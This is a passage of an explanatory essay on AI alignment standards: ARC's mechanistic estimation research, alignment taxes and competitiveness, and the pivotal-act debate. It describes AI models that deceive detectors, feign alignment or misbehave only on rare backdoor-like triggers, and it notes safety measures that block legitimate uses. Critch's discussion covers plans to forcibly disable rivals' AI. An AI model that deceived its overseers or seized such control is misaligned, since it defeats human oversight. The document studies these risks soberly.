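10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one catastrophe. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each from about a million inputs and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million inputs in total.

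Those counts are the bare minimum. For each condition, a million inputs produce one hit on average and none about 37% of the time. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take 100 hits per condition, or 300 million inputs in total. Sampling for the catastrophe itself would also take 100 times as many inputs, so it would still need more than 300 billion times as many as sampling for the conditions separately. But the estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If the second and third always hold when the first does, the catastrophe happens once in a million inputs, a trillion times as often as estimated.

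ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network there is a method that estimates the network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The method receives the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an explanation of their structure that is not much longer than the parameters. To match 10,000 random samples, for example, the method may use about as much computing time as running the network 10,000 times, and its average squared error must be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance of the network's output.

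The principle as first stated had a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply contain the answer. ARC fixes this by choosing a random question about the network after the explanation is complete, and judging the method by its average accuracy across such questions. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to people, and ARC expects that it usually won't.

The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, the method may not assume that a network will behave the same way on new inputs as on those already tested. Suppose a network has 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 that are tested. Sampling suggests an average output of 1. A mechanistic method with a default estimate of 0 would estimate the average as 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, until the network's structure gave a reason to predict similar outputs on the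 remaining inputs. This makes sense if the network might behave well only on inputs that people are likely to test, though it looks perverse for an ordinary network.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle in which another algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation as it goes, taking no more than a fixed multiple of the training time. If this doubles the total cost, the alignment tax is 100%, which ARC's post calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". A tax that stays at 100% fails the shrinking-share condition set by Christiano, who still works on this research, but it could be tolerable. Christiano estimated in 2021 that the cost of a given AI capability halves every year, and at that rate doubling the cost puts a developer about a year behind.

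### Results on random networks

The main theorems so far are about untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. It estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights over random inputs from a bell-shaped distribution.

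Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates, layer by layer, the distribution of the units' values, without running any input through the network. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which are the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more terms takes more computation and, in a wide enough network, gives a more accurate answer.

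For a network of width *n* and a target squared error of *ε*², the computing times grow as follows:

| Method | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | *n*²/*ε*² |
| Basic cumulant method | *n*²/*ε*² |
| Improved cumulant method | *n*/*ε*² |

The basic method matches sampling in speed, and the improved one is faster by a factor of *n*. This speedup applies only when the target is strict enough that sampling would need at least on the order of *n*² samples. Both proofs assume that the number of layers is fixed while the width grows, and that each unit's output is a polynomial function of its input.

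In experiments on networks 256 units wide with a more common type of unit, the improved method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight layers, it was less efficient than sampling once it tracked fourth-order terms. Wu and colleagues measured efficiency by counting arithmetic operations. Their current code does less well on running time, because a small fraction of the operations takes most of the time.

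The results on rare events matter more for safety. The method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. That many random samples would almost always contain no such event.

ARC has found similar methods for other problems. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues matched sampling on several of them, including counting the solutions of random logic formulas (*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, 2026). None of these problems has learned parameters. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares the whole project to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and each step of training is the inductive step, which Hilton expects to be much harder. Hilton's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) reported that the largest trained model ARC believed it more or less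 fully understood had 32 parameters. The researchers had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed.

Even the base case is incomplete. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged in late May that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and invited the public to improve on them. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible ones to be mechanistic. The first main phase used networks with 32 layers, and the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One entrant, skye_nygaard (2026), used the same set of well-spaced inputs for every network and reported a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation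 Estimation*. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make ARC's kind of method more competitive. The first phase shows that the measured advantage depends on the shape of the network, but it doesn't refute the principle, since a better mechanistic method may exist.

A more direct setback came on 4 December with *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026). The team had hoped to prove that some mechanistic method always beats sampling by at least a small margin. With random sampling, the squared error after *N* samples is proportional to 1/*N*, so the sum of the errors over all *N* grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. They conjectured that a mechanistic method could always keep the corresponding sum finite. If they had been right, researchers could have replaced the vague word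 "mechanistic" with a precise test and had AI systems search for methods that pass it.

An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the researchers verified in the proof-checking language Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how often a method looks something up. Extending it to computing time may require a further assumption, but the researchers consider the main conjecture very likely false. The counterexample does not disprove the matching sampling principle, because that principle only requires a method to match sampling, not beat it. Hilton and colleagues call the result "only a small negative update" on the principle and on ARC's wider programme. "Mechanistic" remains undefined, so nobody can yet prove or disprove the principle in full generality.

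### From estimates to safety

The principle, if true, would meet both of Christiano's demands, because it applies to every type of network and every setting of the parameters. ARC's proof addresses only competitiveness, and it compares the method with random sampling rather than with an unaligned AI. Scalability still rests on the assumptions that whatever a highly capable network has learned has a short explanation, and that an algorithm can find that explanation using an amount of compute comparable to training.

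It is also unclear how better estimates would make an AI safe. In June, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the plan. Researchers would detect structure as training adds it, use it to improve the estimate of how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and Winer wrote that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". The researchers have also spent little time lately on what the model should be aligned to.

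Another missing part is a way to tell whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons. Without it, a model cleverer than the catastrophe detector could fool it, and even an excellent estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would not show how likely a catastrophe is. ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look harmless for an unusual reason. Winer admitted he couldn't begin to explain how it would work.

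ARC's blog links to a series of posts on such obstacles by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. One obstacle is that some of what a network learns has no deeper explanation. "Obama" often follows "Barack" because of a fact about the world, and an algorithm that looks for a structural reason behind every regularity could waste all its compute on such facts. Another is that a model could misbehave only when it sees an extremely rare signal, such as the factors of RSA-2048. ARC's answer is to require that a future method's search for dangerous inputs include ones that people can describe but can't produce.

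Another problem is that nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often it will receive each kind of real input, such as a request for help with homework. Winer accepts ordinary sampling to estimate these frequencies. He argues that training may have shaped the model to fool people, but nothing has shaped the outside world to do so. This argument is weaker when the inputs come from other AI systems, as they increasingly do.

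ARC answers doubts about relevance mostly by describing what success would make possible. Hilton argues that good estimates for the most advanced models should expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, even if it behaves well on every training input. Developers could also train a model against a dangerous event that never occurred in training, because the estimate would still account for it. ARC has tried this kind of training only on a toy problem, teaching a random network 8 units wide to imitate one 16 units wide. The training was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method. The argument gives a good reason to want such estimates, but it doesn't make the missing steps easier.

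The December result has changed how ARC divides its effort. The failed conjecture took about a person-year of work. Hilton and colleagues now think this was a mistake even given what they knew at the time, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling such a formal problem. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI that is even better at technical problems.

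## The case for a limited, measurable cost

Developers have to choose alignment techniques for the systems they are building now, without waiting for proof that a technique is both competitive and scalable, and nearly every candidate has some cost. Several researchers therefore keep Christiano's two criteria but treat them as matters of degree. On their view, a technique is good enough if developers who use it can still compete with their actual rivals, and if it works up to the capability level at which they plan to use it. This bar is lower than Christiano's but takes more information to apply, because someone has to estimate the technique's cost and how much cost a developer can bear.

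### Three ways to divide competitiveness

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) called competitiveness "a bit of a murky concept" and split it in two. A technique is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing the whole lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would serve the purposes people want advanced AI for. A technique can meet one standard and fail the other, for example by producing an excellent system two years too late. Both standards allow some loss, since the team may give up part of its lead and its system doesn't have to match the best conceivable AI at everything.

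Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had distinguished between performance (how well a system does the relevant tasks compared with its rivals), cost (how much it costs to build and run), and date (how soon developers can create it). Kokotajlo drew these distinctions while puzzling over rivals who gain an advantage by cutting ethical corners, and used three imagined futures to show when each one matters.

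In the FOOM scenario, an AI system that reaches a certain level improves very rapidly and gives its owners decisive power over everyone else. A project can offer double the capability at half the price and still lose because its system arrives 100 days after a rival's. In the Gradual Economic Takeover scenario, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and nobody holds most of the power. The most successful designs shape the future, so performance and cost decide the outcome and a late start hardly matters. In the Final Conflict scenario, powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, mostly through propaganda and shifting alliances. The side with the most capable AI advisers wins, even if those advisers are expensive.

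A technique can therefore be good enough in one future and useless in another. Kokotajlo guessed that training state-of-the-art AI to have human values would take a long time to get right but would sacrifice little money or performance once it worked. That technique would suit the gradual future but arrive too late for FOOM. He guessed roughly the opposite about iterated distillation and amplification, a family of methods that starts by training AI to imitate people and then scales it up. In FOOM, such a system would only need to reach the level at which rapid improvement begins, and the first project to get close could probably raise the extra money. Kokotajlo called these judgments "mere hot takes", but they illustrate a difficulty for any limited-cost standard. People need some idea of what kind of contest they are in before they can say which costs are tolerable.

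Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax means the aligned model does worse at something than the unaligned baseline. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to turn a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no alignment training, into a sufficiently aligned one.

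| What a technique can cost | Hubinger | Kokotajlo | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished system | Performance competitiveness | Performance | Performance tax |
| Expense of running it | Performance competitiveness, if the expense rules out uses people want | Cost | Performance tax, when converted into computing power |
| Expense of building it | Training competitiveness | Cost | Development tax |
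| Time until it is ready | Training competitiveness | Date | Time-to-deployment tax |

The schemes agree about quality and differ mostly in how they group money and time. Hubinger groups the expense of training with the delay it causes, which makes sense for a team that can trade one for the other. Leike counts time only from when a pretrained model exists, so his measure would miss the delay from a technique that requires a different kind of pretraining, which Kokotajlo's date category would include.

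Kokotajlo's single category for cost combines development costs and performance taxes, which scale differently. Leike roughly guessed that OpenAI spent 5% to 20% as much on developing InstructGPT, an RLHF-trained version of its language model GPT-3, as on GPT-3 itself. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so its share falls as models grow, as Christiano's strict standard requires. A performance tax does not shrink this way. If every answer takes 10% more computing power, the computing bill is 10% higher however many answers the model gives. Leike added that in practice companies put more effort into aligning larger models, since a larger investment justifies it.

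### Grading one proposal

Hubinger graded each of his 11 proposals on four points, two about alignment and two about competitiveness. Outer alignment is about whether people would like a model that pursued its training objective. Inner alignment is about whether training will produce a model that pursues that objective rather than some other one. He wanted all four because a proposal can look good if its supporters ignore half of them. Doing nothing, for example, adds no danger but makes the world no safer.

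One of the proposals, imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, is a form of Christiano's scheme in which people and AI jointly train stronger AI. Developers train a model to imitate the answers that it and a person produce together. For example, a person asked whether a town should build a bridge might have the model estimate the traffic and the cost, then weigh the two. Once the model has learned to answer the whole question, the person can use it for one part of a regional transport plan. Each time the developers give the model a new target to imitate, the person and the earlier version of the model inspect the current one for signs of deception.

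With unlimited training, the model would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Hubinger's assessment of outer alignment therefore depends on whether the tree would give good advice. Developers can choose and instruct the people in it, but those people may still introduce mistakes or bad intentions.

Inner alignment depends on inspectors catching deception early, since a model that is already deceptive may hide the evidence. The inspectors are always at least as strong as the targets the model learned to imitate, but the model may become stronger than those targets if it finds a more compact way of doing what they do. This compression weakens one of the method's safeguards, but Hubinger noted that the method needs it to be competitive. A developer who assessed safety and competitiveness separately could easily overlook the conflict.

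Hubinger thought the method would probably be training-competitive for thinking tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. That would be enough if people mainly want advanced AI for thinking, though the method could still fail if the models are too opaque for any to pass inspection. Performance competitiveness depends on whether suitably trained people can always break a hard task into easier ones. If some tasks need sudden insights that a tree of people can't reproduce, the finished system won't be competitive. Christiano's worry about translation is an example of this problem.

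Each of these grades is conditional. They help researchers see which facts to investigate, but they don't measure the size of the tax. Kokotajlo guessed that the wider family of methods would not be very competitive in performance or cost. Hubinger's more careful analysis leaves that question open, so researchers can't yet judge whether the proposal meets a standard that allows a limited cost.

### Measuring lost performance in computing power

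Developers usually report the performance tax on existing models as points lost on a benchmark, but five lost points in translation and five in question answering may matter very differently to customers. Leike proposed using extra computing power as a common unit. If an aligned model needs *T*% more computing power when it answers to match the unaligned model's performance on some capability, the alignment tax is *T*%.

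One way to use the extra computing power is to generate several answers and keep the best. If the aligned model always needs the best of two, it does twice the work, so the tax is 100%. Leike's next example was a model that needs the best of four on 10% of tasks. He put the tax at 4 × 10% = 40%, but a reader pointed out that this includes the one answer the model would have written anyway. The total work is

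10% × 4 + 90% × 1 = 130%

of the original amount, so the tax is 30%. In general, taking the best of *n* answers on a share *p* of tasks adds *p* × (*n* − 1).

The ten percentage points matter, because Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for companies whose customers can easily switch to a competitor. (He thought AI systems doing alignment research could bear far more, since they don't compete for customers.)

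The size of the tax also depends on how the developer uses the extra computing power. Suppose an unaligned model solves 50% of a set of programming tasks and the aligned one solves 40%, and automatic tests show which solutions work. If a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, at least one of two attempts will succeed 64% of the time. A developer who allows two attempts on a random 42% of tasks gets back to 50% overall, with a 42% tax. One who runs the tests first and retries only after a failure needs a second attempt on 25% of tasks, which lowers the tax to 25% with the same model.

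More attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it refuses a legitimate request every time, the tax in Leike's unit is infinite. Leike described how safety measures in OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 made some legitimate uses harder, a performance tax that benchmarks could easily miss. His arithmetic also leaves out the work of choosing the best answer. Automatic tests may do this with little effort for computer code, but a lawyer may take longer to choose the best piece of legal advice than the model took to write all the answers.

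### Converting cost into delay

A team with a lead needs to know how much of it a given tax would use up. Falling prices offer a way to estimate this. If an aligned system costs twice as much to run as the unaligned baseline, the team can ask how long it will be before the aligned system costs what the baseline costs today. When the aligned system costs *c* times as much as the baseline and prices fall by a factor of *g* each year,

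delay in months = 12 × ln *c* / ln *g*

The research group Epoch AI has estimated *g*. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), David Roodman and Lynette Bye found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The underlying report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 100% tax in a little over three months and a tenfold cost in about eleven months. Christiano's 2021 estimate implied a year for the 100% tax.

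Falling costs do not close the price gap between aligned and unaligned systems, because rivals benefit from the same decline. If a task costs $1 with the unaligned system and $2 with the aligned one, the aligned system will cost $1 after about three months, but by then the unaligned one will cost 50 cents. A developer with a six-month lead could therefore pay a 100% tax and still offer a given capability at a given price before its rivals, while one with no lead would have to find customers willing to pay double. In Kokotajlo's FOOM scenario, where a delay of 100 days is fatal, even three months could decide the outcome.

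The estimated rate of decline depends heavily on which prices one measures. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 75-fold a year just after AI first reached a given score, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability, so some of the early decline may come from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another.

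Louis Yiven Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used posted prices from 86 providers and found a much slower decline over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. This estimate depends on the choice of benchmarks, and changed by 0.49 log points when Zhu excluded those whose questions may have leaked into training data.

| Yearly fall in price | Delay from a 30% tax | Delay from a 100% tax | Delay from a tenfold cost |
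|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (new scores, Epoch AI) | 0.7 months | 1.9 months | 6 months |
| 13-fold (average, Epoch AI) | 1.2 months | 3.2 months | 11 months |
| 4.7-fold (two-year-old scores, Epoch AI) | 2.0 months | 5.4 months | 18 months |
| 2.1-fold (quality-adjusted posted prices, Zhu) | 4.3 months | 11 months | 38 months |

Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more text to do the same job. If that continues, an aligned system that costs twice as much as an unaligned one will never reach today's unaligned price, so the tax can't be expressed as a delay. The price decline in Epoch AI's figures applies to a developer who can always switch to the cheapest model that achieves a given score, but a customer who pays for finished work may see little of it.

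All these figures describe the cost of using AI, so they don't show how much time a team loses if alignment makes training more expensive or if the team has to stop and repair a technique before release. The team needs its own schedule to estimate those delays. Leike gave the example of OpenAI, where alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three months, once the team could reuse much of its code and data.

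### Separate settings for a safety goal

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith goes further than Leike by also relaxing the demand for scalability. His *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* describes any goal for AI safety in terms of six components: what the AI should be capable of, what it must not do, which kinds of work people can get it to perform, how competitive the technique should be, how confident people want to be that the technique has worked (verification), and how confident they want to be that it would also work on more capable models (scaling).

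People can decide separately how competitive an alignment technique must be, how well it must scale, and how strong the evidence for its safety must be. A company might insist on strong evidence that its next model is safe, accept that the model runs 10% slower, and ask for no assurance about the model after that. Christiano's standard requires nearly the maximum competitiveness and scalability, and his demand for security also calls for stronger evidence.

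Carlsmith's own goal is to get the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, without losing control to it. He argues that this goal doesn't strictly require verifying that the AI is safe, though he considers verification important in practice. If the AI is in fact safe, people have succeeded, whether or not they can prove it. He argues that the goal doesn't strictly require scaling either, because people with safe access to one superintelligent system can leave the question of still more capable systems until later.

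Carlsmith's later essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defends the second point at more length. "Safety at all scales" would require people to be in a position to safely build even the most capable AI physically possible. Carlsmith thinks people today shouldn't try to foresee everything that would involve, or assume that one set of techniques has to work throughout. He thinks they would do better to get help from the first safe superintelligent systems. Those systems might report that they can't find a safe way to go further, but then people working alone would not have found one either. The argument requires the first systems to be willing to help keep their successors safe, so Carlsmith's goal still requires some scalability, at least from one generation to the next.

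Carlsmith distinguishes "fully competitive safety" from "adequately competitive safety". Fully competitive safety would let careful developers keep pace with extremely reckless ones all the way to the most capable AI possible, so the alignment tax would have to be extremely low. Adequately competitive safety requires only that the tax be low enough, given the actual competition, that nobody loses control of AI. He argues that this is sufficient, and that reckless developers may become more careful, since they don't want to lose control either. Better information about the risks could persuade them, and careful developers could share techniques that lower the tax.

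Carlsmith's definition of adequacy is hard to use in advance because it identifies the right tax by the absence of a catastrophe. A developer who wants a number has to estimate how far behind its rivals are and how careless they will be, and then work out how large a tax its lead allows. Carlsmith also accepts that someone could solve the problem in his sense and still be too late. A rogue AI might already be loose, the careful developer might have too little power, or its technique might not keep up as the race continues. Christiano's strict standard is meant to cover the last case.

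### The danger of wishful estimates

A graded standard gives researchers more room for the wishful thinking that Christiano wanted to rule out. They have to estimate how large the tax is, how large a tax developers can bear, and how capable systems can become before the technique stops working. An optimistic guess about any one of these can make a bad proposal look acceptable. The price data leave plenty of room for such guesses, since a 100% tax can look like a delay of two months or almost a year, depending on the method of measurement.

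Small costs also compound. Five techniques that each add 10% to the cost of an answer together add 61%, even if each looks affordable to the team that proposes it. A limit on cost therefore has to apply to the whole system, and someone has to track the total.

One argument for the graded bar is that demanding a tax of zero doesn't make the tax any smaller. *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, another of Carlsmith's essays, treats the competitiveness lost by keeping an AI agent's reasoning legible to people as a fact set by nature. People can only discover how large the loss is and decide whether they can cope with it. If it turns out to be 15%, a researcher who rejected the technique at the outset for having any tax will have discarded something many developers could have tolerated. The strict bar also depends on forecasts, because it sets a condition on alignment's future share of resources.

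The objection is much weaker for techniques that developers can already run. They can build the system with and without the technique, publish the difference, and let sceptics repeat the test. Wishful thinking is easier to catch if developers also state, before they see the result, the largest alignment tax they would accept. For a proposal like imitative amplification at superhuman level, developers have nothing to measure yet, and Christiano's reasons for strictness apply almost unchanged.

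Scalability is harder to grade than competitiveness, because a low alignment tax today is weak evidence of when the technique will fail. Leike warned against reading too much into OpenAI's progress from nine months to three. He wrote that more capable models will at some point do work that people struggle to judge, and that the same techniques will then no longer align them. Developers would need AI to help judge that work, and the infrastructure to do this well was still under development when he wrote. The three months measured how quickly OpenAI could repeat an existing method, and a new method could take much longer.

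## The case for aiming only at a decisive, bounded task

The standards described so far assume that an aligned AI will have to keep up with its rivals for as long as they exist. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, doubted that anyone could make an aligned AI that keeps up with reckless competitors throughout the economy, and they thought nobody needed to. In their plan, the first careful group to build powerful AI would end the race with a single pivotal act, and people could then take their time with the harder parts of alignment.

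### Tasks and pivotal acts

A task-directed AGI carries out people's orders one at a time and can finish each with limited effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, as opposed to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an AGI told to paint all cars pink. A safe one would paint the cars and stop, while an unsafe one might go on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars.

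Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users questions before and during the job. It needs only enough power for that job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its developers also have less to explain, since describing how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard but probably easier than describing everything people value. The claimed reduction in difficulty is modest, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One drawback is that a genie's users are tempted to misuse it for as long as they have it.

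A small task doesn't automatically limit the effort an AI puts into it. Soares illustrates this with the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. If the broom is trying to maximize the probability that the cauldron is full, it will keep fetching water even at 99.9%, because one more bucket might raise that probability slightly. Researchers would therefore have to find out how to build an AI that doesn't try too hard.

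The task also has to be decisive. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term "pivotal act" for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligent systems, red if they are good for people and black if they are disastrous. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. Curing cancer isn't pivotal either, because AI developers would go on dealing cards.

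One possible pivotal act is to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, at least for a while. Another is to have a genie build a device that scans the brains of 50 researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In one month, each would have more than 800 years to think. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be short of time.

The narrow definition is meant to stop researchers from calling every useful task "pivotal". Suppose an AI can only produce computer-checked proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. Such an AI would be very safe, and mathematics is relevant to alignment, but nobody has named a theorem whose proof would end the race.

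### The strawberry problem

Yudkowsky's minimal test of alignment is to have an AGI put on a plate two strawberries that are identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, without causing a catastrophe. Nobody can make such a copy with present technology, so the AI would have to invent powerful new tools that could also do great harm. It would have to use them only for what its users asked and stop when it had finished. Supporters of the plan think that stopping others from building dangerous AI would be similar in kind and difficulty.

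The test leaves out most of what people mean by good values, since an AI could pass it while knowing almost nothing about justice or happiness. The ambitious alternative is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. Supporters of the bounded task hope to reach that goal eventually, but expect to need decades of experience with working AGI first.

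Yudkowsky also wrote in 2022 that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nearly all the difficulty was in making extinction less than nearly certain, and that a team that managed this could probably reduce the risk to under 5% with slightly more effort.

### What happens to the two criteria

Under this plan, an aligned AI can be slow, expensive and useless for most jobs. It doesn't have to be competitive as long as its developers have enough lead time to complete the task before anyone else builds a system that could cause a catastrophe. An alignment tax of 1,000% would ruin a company that sells AI services, but a team with one task could accept it if the team still finished first.

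In an exchange with Yudkowsky below the Arbital page, Christiano objected that an AI that has to ask people for every objective would be at an "incredible disadvantage". People would need advice from other AI systems to make good decisions, those systems would need instructions too, and the human work could grow exponentially. He preferred an AI that predicts what its users would say and consults them only occasionally. Yudkowsky expected such predictions to fail at the most critical moments. He thought it would be much easier to have an AI make a burrito with few side effects than to have it predict what people would think of the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. Christiano's objection is very strong if the AI has to compete in business for decades, but it matters much less if people need the AI for only one project.

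Scalability becomes less demanding too, because the technique has to work only at the capability level the task requires. Yudkowsky suggested in *Limited AGI* that developers could also restrict the AI's powers, so that it never runs a dangerous search whose result they would have to trust. But more power helps with almost any goal, so the AI would tend to seek it. An AI with general abilities can also often work out the skills its developers tried to withhold.

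The necessary level is also high. Developers can't rehearse a pivotal act with a system that might kill everyone if it fails, so they would have to align the AI under safe conditions and rely on the alignment lasting under dangerous ones. The technique still has to survive one large jump, though not unlimited progress, and Yudkowsky considers that jump the source of much of the danger. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) disputes that there will be a drastic jump, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

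### How much lead a careful team needs

Yudkowsky's 2017 estimate of the extra time a careful project needs, in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, implies a minimum lead. If the reckless project takes *T* months,

extra time for the careful project ≥ the smaller of *T*/2 and 24 months

Suppose the reckless project takes 36 months. Half of that is 18 months, which is below the 24-month limit, so the careful project takes at least 54 months. It needs a lead of at least 18 months to finish at the same time, and more if the pivotal act takes a while. The limit applies once the reckless project would take more than four years.

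Besides rockets and NASA's software, Yudkowsky pointed to space probes, which engineers check very carefully because they can't correct them after launch. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had to keep their code small and approve each part of it. Surgeons take longer to operate on people than they would on large plants if they were allowed to kill 10% of the plants. Yudkowsky thought that a strict demand for safety, or for working the first time in conditions nobody can test, would normally add 50% to development time on its own. An aligned AGI has to meet several such demands at once.

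He also listed ways he expected caution to slow down an AI team. A careful team might build a separate AI to inspect the main one and have people approve every major action. The team could not rent computers from Amazon if it didn't trust the company with its code. When something surprising happened, it would stop to find the cause, while a reckless team would try patches until the system ran again.

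Soares's *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, written in July 2017, imagines a company that could have a self-improving AI within a year if it ignored the consequences. The company wants an alarm for dangerous thoughts but can't read the system's thoughts well enough to build one. When the company forbids the system to think about deceiving people, the system can no longer ask its programmers useful questions. When the company stops it from thinking too hard about geopolitics, the system can't think at all, because an unrelated part had come to depend on those thoughts. Soares warned that the list was narrow and that the worst problems would appear earlier. An introduction added later says that a careful group should hope to reach AGI with a lead of more than a year, and needs enough secrecy and security to keep that lead.

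Yudkowsky chose his comparisons from fields known for extreme caution, so they are weak evidence for the 50% figure. OpenAI's first round of alignment training for GPT-3 took only half the 18 months in the example. But GPT-3 could not have destroyed the world, so OpenAI could release it, learn from its faults and try again.

### The leads developers have in 2026

Public measurements show nothing close to an 18-month lead. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* covers a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March, Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53% of the time.

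The leading lab also changes often. Globaia, which visualises global trends, used data from Epoch AI's index of general capability, a combination of more than 50 benchmarks, to track the highest score over time. That score rose from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in late 2026, and the record passed from one lab to another 12 times, about once every four months.

Even open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed models. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months on Epoch AI's index from January 2026, up from about three in the previous October's analysis.

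If a careful company's whole lead were four months, it would have less than a quarter of the 18 months it needs in the example. That lead would satisfy Yudkowsky's minimum only if the reckless project took eight months or less. The plan might still work if AGI is very close and the remaining alignment work is short, but MIRI's own estimate of more than a year suggests the work wouldn't be short.

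Edwards and Emberson point out that the true gap may be larger because companies sometimes hold back their most capable models. A team with an important secret idea could also be much closer to AGI than its benchmark scores suggest, because those scores measure what its models can do now. But the benchmark record changes hands every few months, which makes a hidden lead of 18 months hard to believe. Yudkowsky himself guessed in 2021 that AGI would, at best, stay limited to a few groups for three months to two years.

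### The danger of planning to act alone

Trying to win such a lead could shorten it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch considered a company that planned to shut down its rivals by force, for example by hacking their computers or sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware. He expected the intention alone to do harm long before the company could carry out the plan. Other organisations would stop cooperating with it, and its own staff would begin to distrust each other. Rivals would learn of the plan from departing employees, fear for their property and safety, and take more risks to build a powerful AI first. If the company did build one, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could intervene.

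Critch agreed that if the first group built a safe AGI and the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably cause human extinction. But he denied that the first group therefore had to stop the others itself. Before it reached AGI, it would probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those people could then help bring in regulation. Critch also favoured developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies were not the ones planning it.

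Critch's alternative, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), is to spread the work over many states and companies. For example, they could make the internet much more secure and install devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed the system on the world, but a pivotal process if some institutions designed the devices and others installed them in their own territory. Critch thought such a process would be safer and more practical than leaving everything to one lab, though he did not predict that it would succeed.

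Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices and monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another reader responded to the earlier essay that supporters of pivotal acts had considered regulation but were much more pessimistic about persuading institutions such as the United Nations to act.

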